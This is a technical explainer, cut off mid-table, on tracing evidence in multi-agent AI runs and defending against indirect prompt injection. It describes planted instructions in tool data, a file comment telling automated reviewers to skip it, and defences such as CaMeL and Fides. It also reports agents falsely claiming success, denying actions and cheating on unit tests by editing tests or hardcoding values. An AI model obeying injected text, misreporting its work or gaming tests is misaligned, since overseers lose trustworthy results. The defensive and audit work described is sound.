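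More detailed logging doesn't help with the lower half of the table, because an ordinary step log already contains Use and Generate, and no log contains Support. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders to focus on a way to rerun steps and on agreed rules for judging support, instead of on logging every token. They also separate an agent's citation from a reader's judgment that the source supports the claim, because the agent can be wrong about its own sources.

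An output can change a decision without justifying it. On one database tool in the study by Lyu and colleagues, agents finished after passing checks that had never connected to a working database. The passing checks triggered the decision to finish but didn't support the claim that the program worked. The verdict on file 17 similarly depends on the shortened text, because it would probably have been different if the sub-agent had received the whole file. But half a file can't support a claim about all of it. Line 150 contradicts the verdict even though no agent received it, because whether two texts contradict each other depends on their content.

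A program produces the evidence view by keeping the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive links and dropping the other five kinds. It adds a "support candidate" where content may have reached a claim through intermediate steps but nobody has judged whether it supports the claim. In the survey's worked example, 20 links become seven, plus four candidates. For file 17, a candidate would join lines 1 to 100 to the verdict. Each candidate marks a judgment that somebody still has to make. The program doesn't add a candidate if an agent has already cited the content for the claim, so an auditor has to review those citations as well.

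### Three gaps in 71 works

Wang and colleagues started from 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new that met their criteria. They ended up with 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and three standards. They screened the works without an independent second reader and describe the collection as curated, so the gaps they found may not hold for the whole field.

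- Few systems use detailed provenance for more than one purpose. Those that check claims mostly look at retrieved documents and final answers, while those that guard tool calls often don't check whether the evidence supports a claim.
- None of the 25 benchmark entries tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs to the final answer and any repair. None supplies correct labels for more than two of the nine relations.
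- The descriptions of the surveyed systems give little sign that anything protects their traces against later changes.

The missing labels matter most for linking claims to evidence, because without them nobody can measure how well a system recovers the full graph. They are also hard to produce. For example, two careful annotators can disagree on whether a step depends on a passage it received but didn't need.

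### W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

Several of the nine relations come from *PROV-DM*, a 2013 standard from the web standards body W3C. It describes how something came to exist in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the route audit, the text of file 17 is an entity and the call that read it is an activity. An agent in this standard is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, so it can be a person as well as a program. The standard can express that a call used a file or that one text derives from another, but it has no relation for support or contradiction.

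*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard with types for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. A programmer adds one line of code to mark a tool function, and the software then records the function's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the model records prompts and responses in the same way. When a tool relies on a model's response, the software links the two.

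Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several settings for the next one, another program scores them, and GPT-4o chooses. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the object. With the graph, a researcher can trace a bad choice back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, and forward to every later decision it affected.

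In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues demonstrated such queries on a workflow that imitates the real one, but they didn't measure accuracy. In the route audit, a query could retrieve the prompt and response behind "file 17 is safe", but somebody would still have to notice that the prompt contained only half of the file.

### Following the verdict on file 17

The owner can trace the verdict back by hand:

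1. The final report lists file 17 as safe. The model call that wrote it received the merged table.
2. The table's row for file 17 contains an empty list of unprotected routes, which the script copied from the sub-agent's answer.
3. The sub-agent's answer contains that empty list and an explanation that names each route it saw. The model call that wrote it received one tool result.
4. The tool result contains lines 1 to 100, and every route in them calls `requireLogin`.
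5. The file on disk has 200 lines, with an unprotected route on line 150.

The claim is broader than its evidence, even though every link from the report to the tool result is intact and no agent distorted what it received. "File 17 is safe" means that every route in all 200 lines has a login check. The tool result supports this for the first 100 lines but does not cover the rest, so the trace does not support the verdict as written.

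A report of an unprotected route can cite the line where it occurs, but a safe verdict has no single line to cite because its evidence is the whole file. An empty list of findings looks the same whether the sub-agent checked 200 lines, 100 or none. People are also less likely to recheck a file that an audit calls safe, so safe verdicts need to state which lines were checked even more than reports of unprotected routes do.

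### Rejecting verdicts on lines that nobody read

The owner can make the sub-agents attach evidence to every finding and have a program check it. The harness gives each file read an identifier, and stores the path, the first and last line returned and a hash of the file. A sub-agent has to return the identifier and the range of lines that its verdict covers. The harness adds the hash, since a model might miscopy its 64 characters. A finding then looks like this:

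```json
{
  "file": "routes/orders.ts",
  "verdict": "safe",
  "result_id": "read-0412",
  "lines": [1, 200],
  "hash": "5f1c...e09a"
}
```

The program compares the finding with the harness's own record. Here `reads` contains only the reads made by the same sub-agent, and `file` describes the file as it is on disk now.

```python
def check(finding, reads, file):
    read = reads.get(finding["result_id"])
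    if read is None or read["path"] != finding["file"]:
        return "rejected: no such read"
    first, last = finding["lines"]
    if first < read["first"] or last > read["last"]:
        return "rejected: cites lines the tool did not return"
    if finding["verdict"] == "safe" and (first, last) != (1, file["lines"]):
        return "rejected: covers only part of the file"
    if finding["hash"] != file["hash"]:
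        return "rejected: the file has changed"
    return "accepted"
```

The wrong verdict on file 17 now fails the check whichever range the sub-agent gives. Lines 1 to 100 cover only part of the file, and lines 1 to 200 include the second half, which the tool didn't return. The earlier workflow script relied on the sub-agent to report the last line it had read, whereas this program uses the harness's count.

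The harness has to take that count from the text that reached the model. If it records the range the sub-agent requested, or shortens the result after counting, the check will miss the error it is meant to catch. A file read in sections needs several identifiers, with no gaps between their ranges. If a verdict relies on a login check in a shared file, it should cite the read of that file too. The script should list rejected findings as "not checked" instead of dropping them.

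The program can't check whether the sub-agent judged the lines correctly, so a sub-agent that received all 200 lines but overlooked line 150 would pass. To catch that, the owner can require an entry for every route, with its line number and the exact text of its login check. A program can then confirm each quotation and search the file for routes that have no entry. A person, a test or another agent still has to check whether `requireLogin` stops a visitor.

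### Who makes the link

Route verdicts are easy to link to tool output because each concerns one file and has a fixed format. A written report is harder to link because it may combine dozens of tool results in a few paragraphs. The software that runs the code can record the links, the model can state them as it writes, or another agent can look for them afterwards.

| Source of the link | When a model paraphrases | When a model supplies a value itself |
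| :- | :- | :- |
| The interpreter that runs the code | It links the new text to everything the model received | It gives the invented value the same links as a real one |
| The model that writes the claim | It may cite the right passage for a claim that it has changed | It may cite a real source that doesn't contain the value |
| A citation agent | It may miss the source or accept a distorted claim | It may find a passage that matches by coincidence |

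An interpreter can link values to their sources by attaching a label to each value that stays with it when the program copies, filters or combines values. If a script reads file 17 and keeps only the lines that contain `router.`, each of those lines keeps the identifier of the read. If a script calculates a value that a tool should have supplied, as in the circumference example, the value lacks a tool's label. The labels become imprecise when a value passes through a model, because the interpreter can record what the model received but cannot determine what it used. If the interpreter labels the model's reply with every input, a sentence about file 17 in the final report is linked to all 40 answers.

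*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, FIDES, which relies on labels and known paths between tools. In half of the 400 test scenarios, content from an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action. FIDES found 54 percent of these cases, but only 50.5 percent of its alarms were correct, about what random guessing would achieve. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. Since FIDES analyzes paths between tools, these results don't show how well an interpreter that tracks individual values would do.

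NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' own system, works from the finished trace. It compares the wording and meaning of the source with those of the action. If they don't match, it tests whether the action would still have happened without the source. It found 93.5 percent of the cases, and 92.1 percent of its alarms were correct. Ten of its 13 misses involved content that the model had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved later from memory. Most of its 16 false alarms came from scenarios where the output only shared a topic with the source, or where the model could have supplied the information without it. Cai and colleagues also built the benchmark, which may favour their system. The benchmark measures influence, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a source supports a claim.

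*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested the citations that 14 models wrote when answering research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the cited links worked and at least 80 percent led to relevant pages. However, the cited page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

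These figures may understate how well the models cite, because the program that extracted the citations applied each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. Other tests give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists citation accuracy of 78 to 94 percent on one benchmark, though the best system on another reached only 65 percent for citation quality.

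An accuracy score also doesn't account for missing citations. In an example from *DeepTRACE* (2025), an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and its sources could support ten correct citations. The answer's accuracy is 4/7, but its thoroughness is 4/10.

Software can at least prevent invented quotations. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that divides a document into sentences. Claude marks the ones it is citing, and the software returns their text and position. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid. Willison compares the feature to Deterministic Quoting, an earlier technique in which software copies quotations so that the model can't reword them. But a valid pointer doesn't prove that the cited text supports the claim. Every citation for file 17 could be a genuine line from its first half. The feature also doesn't guarantee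 a citation for every value. It may return few or none if the prompt asks for only JSON, which makes it awkward for sub-agents that have to answer in that format.

Anthropic's 2025 research system leaves citations to a separate agent. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, this agent goes through the documents and the finished report to find the places that each claim should cite. It may find a passage that supports the claim but that the writing agent never used, in which case the link doesn't record where the claim came from. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations during and after writing on four datasets. It found a trade-off between how much of an answer gets citations and how many of those citations are correct. With both approaches, citation quality depended mainly on retrieving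 the right documents.

### Tracing unsupported sentences back through the agents

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses links found after a run to locate errors in three open-source research systems. The method compares a sentence that its citations don't support with the input of the agent that wrote it. If that agent introduced the error, the search ends. Otherwise, the method moves to the agent that supplied the relevant input, and continues until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

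In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Most of these were lost or incomplete citations, but about 30 percent were claims that the orchestrator's input didn't support. The tracing method may overstate the orchestrator's share, because it checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds. If a sub-agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

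People who labelled 50 of the sentences agreed with the method's classification 76 percent of the time. Like Jeffries's verifiers, the method would probably miss the kind of error found in file 17, because it assumes that each agent's input is faithful to the source.

The error rates of individual agents support giving each sub-agent one document. In AI-Q, extracts from a single page were wrong 3.8 percent of the time, while summaries of all the pages found by a search had mistakes in 62 percent of the sampled sentences. Although summarising is harder than extracting, summaries of single pages in a second system, MS-Agent, had mistakes in only 0.9 percent of sentences.

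Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts in place of the sub-agents' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and the share of citations that were correct rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. When they instead told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, the two figures rose to 69.6 and 91.0 percent. The test covered 50 questions, and the standard errors on the first measure are 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain on that measure is uncertain. In the route audit, giving the orchestrator the original extracts would mean passing it the cited lines along with each verdict.

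## Limiting what an untrusted tool output can cause

Passing the cited lines to the orchestrator gives it better evidence, but it also exposes the orchestrator, which may have permission to edit code, to text from the route files. Anyone who can change a route file can add text that the model receives in the same context window as its instructions.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves text in a file, email or web page that a tool later returns, and the model obeys it as though the user had written it. The text can also spread to other agents. A sub-agent that can only read files may repeat it in its answer, and the orchestrator, which has more tools, may act on it or copy it into another sub-agent's task.

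Developers can train models to ignore such text, or can mark it as data in the prompt. These measures help, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them. A stricter approach is to assume that the text will sometimes fool a model, and to limit what can happen next.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

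CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, develops an idea of Willison's: one model makes the plan and another reads the untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism, which works roughly like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted data. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
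2. An interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls. The results go into variables whose contents the planning model doesn't see.
3. When the program needs a model to understand a text, it sends the text to a second model. This reader has no tools and can only return a value, such as a list of line numbers.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources, as described in the previous section, and also with the people who may read it.
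5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

For the route audit, the program might look like this:

```python
findings = {}
for path in route_files:
    text = read_file(path)
    findings[path] = ask_reader(
        "Which lines define a route without calling requireLogin?",
        text, returns=list[int])
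send_report(to="owner", body=findings)
```

The planning model set the loop, the tools and the recipient before the program opened any file. A sentence in a file can change the numbers in `findings`, but it can't make the program delete something, because the program contains no delete call. The policies deal with harmful data inside a legitimate call. For example, a policy can block an email that would send private code to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

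Wang and colleagues classify CaMeL as a defence that tracks how untrusted data spreads. Its labels also record provenance, but CaMeL uses them to stop a call before it runs rather than to explain a result afterwards.

### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking systems. Its attacks are instructions planted in the data that the tools return. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on it. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Under attack, CaMeL completed 31 percent of its tasks, about the same share as without attacks. These low completion rates may understate CaMeL's performance, because a competitor adapted it.

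CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because of its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning them on halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

Planning in advance can also prevent agents from completing their tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because a tool result made a new step necessary and the program had no branch for it. In the route audit, an ordinary orchestrator that learns from file 5 about a shared login check can tell the other sub-agents, but CaMeL can do so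 only if the plan already has a branch for such a discovery.

### Wrong answers that break no policy

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a call to the plan, and that every call satisfies the policies, provided the interpreter tracks the labels correctly. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the reader is still a model that an injection can fool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a reader drafting an email reply may write one that serves the attacker. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that makes the reader return an empty summary. An empty list of unprotected routes would likewise pass every policy.

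Tool outputs can also cause errors without an attacker. The label on the shortened text of file 17 would correctly name its source but wouldn't show that half of the file was missing. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw similar errors on AssetOpsBench, where some sub-agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for other machines or dates. The orchestrator's program, written beforehand, sometimes continued as if it had received the requested data.

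Untrusted data can also determine which of a program's existing branches runs. If the program closes a security ticket whenever the list of findings is empty, a reader that is tricked into returning an empty list can cause the ticket to be closed. The builder should therefore keep consequential actions out of branches that an untrusted value can trigger, or require a person to approve them.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It also depends on the interpreter, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. They built their own agent on an interpreter whose security proofs are machine-checked in Lean. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

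Another weakness is that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily require that something happen before the run ends. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It maps the program's possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that finishes without closing an incident ticket. If it finds one, it gives the planning model a description of the path so the model can repair the program. But the map doesn't specify how many times a loop runs, so CaMeLoT couldn't confirm that the audit covers all 40 files.

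### How Fides restricts an ordinary agent loop

Microsoft's Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues introduced, lets the model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Each piece of data carries a label with two parts:

- Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. Anything that draws on untrusted data is untrusted.
- Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, then only {Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla} may read a text based on both.

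One basic policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the action's arguments are trusted. Another allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Builders can combine these policies or relax them for particular tools and arguments.

Fides puts untrusted results into variables to keep the model's context trusted. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the harness refuses later calls that require a trusted context. Alternatively, a reader model without tools can answer a yes-or-no question about the contents. A policy may accept that answer because a single bit can't carry an instruction, although the answer may still be wrong.

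The table shows Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo results with GPT-4o. The right-hand column averages the completion rates for the four groups of tasks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| Fides without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

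The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. Hiding the data prevented most attacks, but only the policy checks stopped the rest.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons undervalue these defences. Many agents without labels ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when an action fails a policy check.

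The agent Prudentia adds three things to Fides. It tells the model about the labels and policies, makes the model plan before opening a variable, and lets the model ask the user to approve a text instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

| Agent, using GPT-5 | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
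| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The improvement depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than Fides (42.5 percent versus 50.3 percent) and needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8. Prudentia also uses more tokens. With o4-mini, the average input for the office tasks rose from about 9,800 tokens to 32,400.

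Approving a whole text is also riskier than approving one action. If the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, Prudentia treats that instruction as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume the user would notice and stop an attack, and leave the design of the approval screen to later work.

### When every agent has its own CaMeL

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Suppose an orchestrator's program inserts text from one sub-agent into the task for another. The orchestrator's planning model never receives the text, but the second sub-agent's planning model treats it as part of its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the text loses its untrusted status when it passes between agents.

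Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each delegation in two:

```python
fixer(
    message="Add a login check to the routes on the given lines.",
    variables={"path": path, "lines": findings[path]},
)
```

The sub-agent's planning model reads only `message`. Its program can use the contents of `variables`, which keep their labels. The interpreter blocks the call if `message` depends on any tool output, so enforcement doesn't rely on the orchestrator to keep tool output out of `message`.

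Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several sub-agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model, and the table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
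| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from only about nine attacks, but boundary laundering explains all of them. GPT-5.5's score without a defence doesn't prove the model is safe, because Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

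On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL covers only systems in which each sub-agent has a single parent, and it inherits the gaps in CaMeL's interpreter.

### Weaker measures in everyday tools

A builder can get part of this protection just by dividing permissions among agents. Anthropic recommends a pattern called quarantine for jobs such as sorting public bug reports. The agents that read the reports can't take high-privilege actions, and other agents act on the information. But without labels, an acting agent may still receive an instruction inside a summary.

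The restriction has to be in place before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proves that if, at the first untrusted read, the harness removes every tool an injection could call and never restores them, an injection can't leak more than the same agent could already reveal while doing its task. The proof covers a single agent with a fixed plan and injections that each trigger one call. The guarantee would hold even for an agent with no tools, so it doesn't show that the agent can still do its job.

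Claude Code also tracks where some instructions came from. In auto mode, a classifier reviews agents' actions in place of the user. When a workflow script writes a sub-agent's prompt, Anthropic marks that prompt as computed text so the classifier doesn't count it as a request from the user. A user can start a workflow by typing the keyword `ultracode`, but since version 2.1.210, a pull request comment containing the keyword no longer starts one.

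These marks are coarser than CaMeL's labels because they cover the whole prompt and do not separate the owner's instructions from text that the script copied from a file. The classifier can still misjudge an action.

### A comment that asks the reader to skip the file

Suppose file 23 has an unprotected route and a comment with a request for automated reviewers to skip the file. The owner treats all 40 files as untrusted because the audit is meant to check them.

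| What the comment might cause | What prevents it |
| :- | :- |
| The audit leaves out file 23 | The script loops over the owner's list of files |
| The sub-agent changes the code | It has only reading tools |
| Other sub-agents skip their files | Each has its own context window and reads one file |
| The orchestrator obeys the comment | The script returns only paths, line numbers and fixed status words |
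| The sub-agent reports file 23 as safe | None of these rules |

The earlier workflow script needs a change to satisfy the fourth row, because it returns two fields of free text to the orchestrator. The owner can make `missing` a list of integers:

```javascript
missing: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'integer' } },
```

The other field, `notes`, can go to a file for a person to read. The script can look up the cited lines itself when it prepares the report for the owner.

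Labels don't help with the last row, because all 40 verdicts come from untrusted files and carry the same label. The earlier rule that every route needs an entry quoting its login check does help, because the file counts as "not checked" if the sub-agent obeys the comment and returns no entries. The harness can also blank out comments before the sub-agent reads the file, keeping the line numbers unchanged. Comments can't check a login, so removing them loses no evidence, but other text in the file could still mislead the model.

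Reading and editing are harder to separate when repairing file 23, because the agent that adds the login check has to do both. The owner can limit the agent to that one file in a separate working copy, and should approve the exact edit rather than general use of the editing tool. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected call uses up a general approval that the user had meant for something else.

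## Auditing a finished run

The owner of the 40 route files has a report that lists file 17 as safe and a trace that contains the shortened read behind it. No call failed, so the audit starts without any sign that something is wrong. This order puts the cheap checks first:

1. Count the results that arrived against the results that should have arrived.
2. Check the agents' reports against the raw tool outputs.
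3. If a report is wrong, locate the step that decided it.
4. Replay the run from that step without the suspected cause, and see whether the outcome changes.
5. Fix the cause and confirm the fix on a new run.

Counting catches checks that a script silently dropped, like the empty results in Anthropic's sample workflow. Counting files doesn't catch the error in file 17, but counting lines does. If each of the 40 files has 200 lines, the sub-agents should have received 8,000 lines, but they received 7,900.

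### Sampling files or searching the trace

If a report relies on 40 sub-agent verdicts, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the probability that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45. The report therefore has about a 55 percent chance of containing at least one error.

The owner could recheck some files at random or search the trace for reads that returned fewer lines than the file contains.

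| Method | Chance of finding the error in file 17 | Files to reread |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Recheck ten random files | 25% at best | 10 |
| Recheck 38 random files | 95% at best | 38 |
| Search the trace for cut-off reads | Certain, if the harness recorded both line counts | Only those with a cut-off read |

The chances of catching an error with random rechecks are upper limits, because a recheck that uses the same file-reading tool reads only the same half of file 17. A clean sample also proves little, since ten random rechecks would all come up clean about 5 percent of the time even if nine of the 40 verdicts were wrong.

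A search of the trace finds only the faults that somebody thought to search for. If a sub-agent received all 200 lines of a file but overlooked an unprotected route on line 150, the trace shows a normal read. The owner should therefore run the search first and then check a sample of the remaining files. The sample should come mainly from files marked safe, since somebody will open the others anyway to repair them.

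The 55 percent figure also depends on the errors being independent. If a faulty tool made all 40 verdicts wrong in 2 percent of runs and none in the rest, the average number of errors per run would still be 0.8, but 98 percent of reports would have no errors. Rechecking a single file properly would then expose a bad run.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

The sub-agent for file 17 honestly explained a wrong verdict. Other agents' accounts have been incomplete or false. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that, in two of its tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work. A month earlier it had described an agent that falsely denied something it had done. In Li's experiment with lost replies, agents usually reported success even when they had carried out an action twice.

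An agent's account is still useful because it contains statements that the owner can check.

| Statement in the account | What to compare it with |
| :- | :- |
| "I read the whole file." | Lines returned to the model and lines on disk |
| "All tests pass." | The output of a test run that came after the last edit |
| "I changed only file 23." | The differences between the code before and after the run |
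| "Nothing blocked the work." | Failed calls, refused permissions and missing files |

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) makes such statements part of every tool call. Its harness, also called EPISTEME, runs a shell command only if the agent gives the command's type and a reason of at least 20 characters. With three of the seven types, such as collecting information or testing a hypothesis, the agent commits to changing nothing. The other four cover changes, such as editing the code or undoing an earlier edit.

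The harness compares the files before and after each command. If an agent declares a command read-only and the command changes a file, the harness records a contradiction. It writes this record outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't alter it. In a stricter mode, the harness also refuses to run commands that the agent declared read-only but whose text looks like an edit.

The test used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with unit tests that contradict the specification. An agent can pass only by changing the tests or by tailoring its code to them. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of those runs, or 90 percent, the agent disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons. In one, for example, the agent proposed replacing a formula with a table of the expected values.

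The automatic comparison found contradictions in only three runs, and in all three the stated reasons had already disclosed the cheating. One cause of the low count is that agents mostly edited code through a separate file tool. The harness assigns that tool's type, so there is no declaration to contradict. The 90 percent therefore measures how openly these two models described their cheating. Bobadilla and colleagues report no comparison runs in which reasons weren't required, so it's unclear how many agents would have disclosed the cheating anyway. A model that leaves out obstacles might also write blander reasons.

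EPISTEME would find nothing wrong with file 17, because the sub-agent would declare that it was collecting information and the read would change no files. An auditor would still have to compare line counts to catch the error.

### When a verifier makes the same mistake

An owner who can't check every statement by hand may start a second sub-agent to verify the first one's work. Suppose this verifier catches nine out of ten errors when it works from its own evidence, but none that come from an input both sub-agents share.

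| Arrangement | Wrong verdicts left per check | Chance of at least one among 40 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No verifier | 2% | 55% |
| Verifier, no errors from shared input | 0.2% | 8% |
| Verifier, half of the errors from shared input | 1.1% | 36% |
| Verifier, all errors from shared input | 2% | 55% |

The verifier's skill matters less than whether it shares the faulty input, as Jeffries's verifiers did. That input can also be the reference answer used for grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-review agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses. A software bug had recorded the contract as compliant, so the judge marked the agent's answer wrong.

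Conversation between agents can also spread mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from teams of agents estimating probabilities. In one, agents working in sequence reached a confident estimate because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In the other, agents that criticised each other's answers persuaded a correct minority to change its answer. A verifier should therefore reach its own verdict before it sees any others.

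A separate agent may audit a run better than the agent that produced it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that showed models identical wrong claims, either as their own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate of explicit corrections was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claims were not presented as the model's own thoughts.

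Running the code gives a verifier evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of it. For the route audit, a program could start a test copy of the application with invented data and request every address without logging in. Any route that returns private data has no working login check. This works best for routes that only return data, since requesting a route that deletes records would change the test copy.

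*Verifying the Verifiers* tested a judge that could run code and tests to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault in failed programming runs. The best version, using GPT-5.2 Codex, scored 0.833 for agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Human annotators scored 0.929 for agreement with each other. Being able to run code did not help every model, and weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

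A verifier can also fail by objecting to everything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a language model that judged 660 customer-service runs, of which 64 had succeeded. The model called 99 percent of the runs failures, so it recognised few of the successful ones. The owner can test for both problems by giving the verifier some files with planted errors and some without.

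### Who&When and the MAST categories

Once the owner knows that a report is wrong, the next task is failure attribution, identifying the agent and the step responsible for the failed run. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made this a standard test for language models. It contains 184 failed runs in two groups, one of 126 mostly short runs and one of 58 much longer runs. Each run is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The first methods found the decisive step in 25.5 percent of runs in the first group and 8.8 percent in the second.

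MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, also appeared in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and has 14 kinds of failure. The table groups these kinds into three categories, with shares from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

| Category | Share of failures | Example from the route audit |
| :- | :- | :- |
| System design | 44.2% | A sub-agent ignores the instruction to read to the last line |
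| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | The orchestrator ignores a note about a shared login check |
| Task verification | 23.5% | No agent compares the lines read with the length of the file |

The error in file 17 would probably count as missing or incomplete verification, which makes up 8.2 percent of all failures. But the label wouldn't prove that the missing check caused the wrong report. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that MAST also found verification failures in many successful runs. A reader of the finished trace can see that two things happened together, but has to change one to learn whether it caused the other.

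The fault may lie outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the environment first, because a broken dependency or a wrong permission can make a correct action look faulty. It also recommends recording the verdict as unresolved when the evidence fits several causes.

### How TraceElephant tests attribution

Alongside its labels, the Who&When benchmark contains the agents' outputs but not the full inputs that led to them, which a programmer would normally use. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing information makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 percent of the benchmark's runs. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark with complete traces and software for rerunning each system.

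They collected 380 runs and kept the 220 that failed:

| System | How it works | Failed runs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team of agents for each task | 85 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed team | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | A single agent edits code with tools | 44 |

Three annotators with experience of debugging such systems labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Before they discussed any cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then worked through their differences until all three agreed on every label. Experts with the whole trace can evidently read the same failure differently, so a program that disagrees with a label isn't always wrong.

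In the main tests, GPT-4o looked for the error. The best method without replay let it browse the trace and open the full input and output of any step.

| What GPT-4o could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
| :- | :- | :- |
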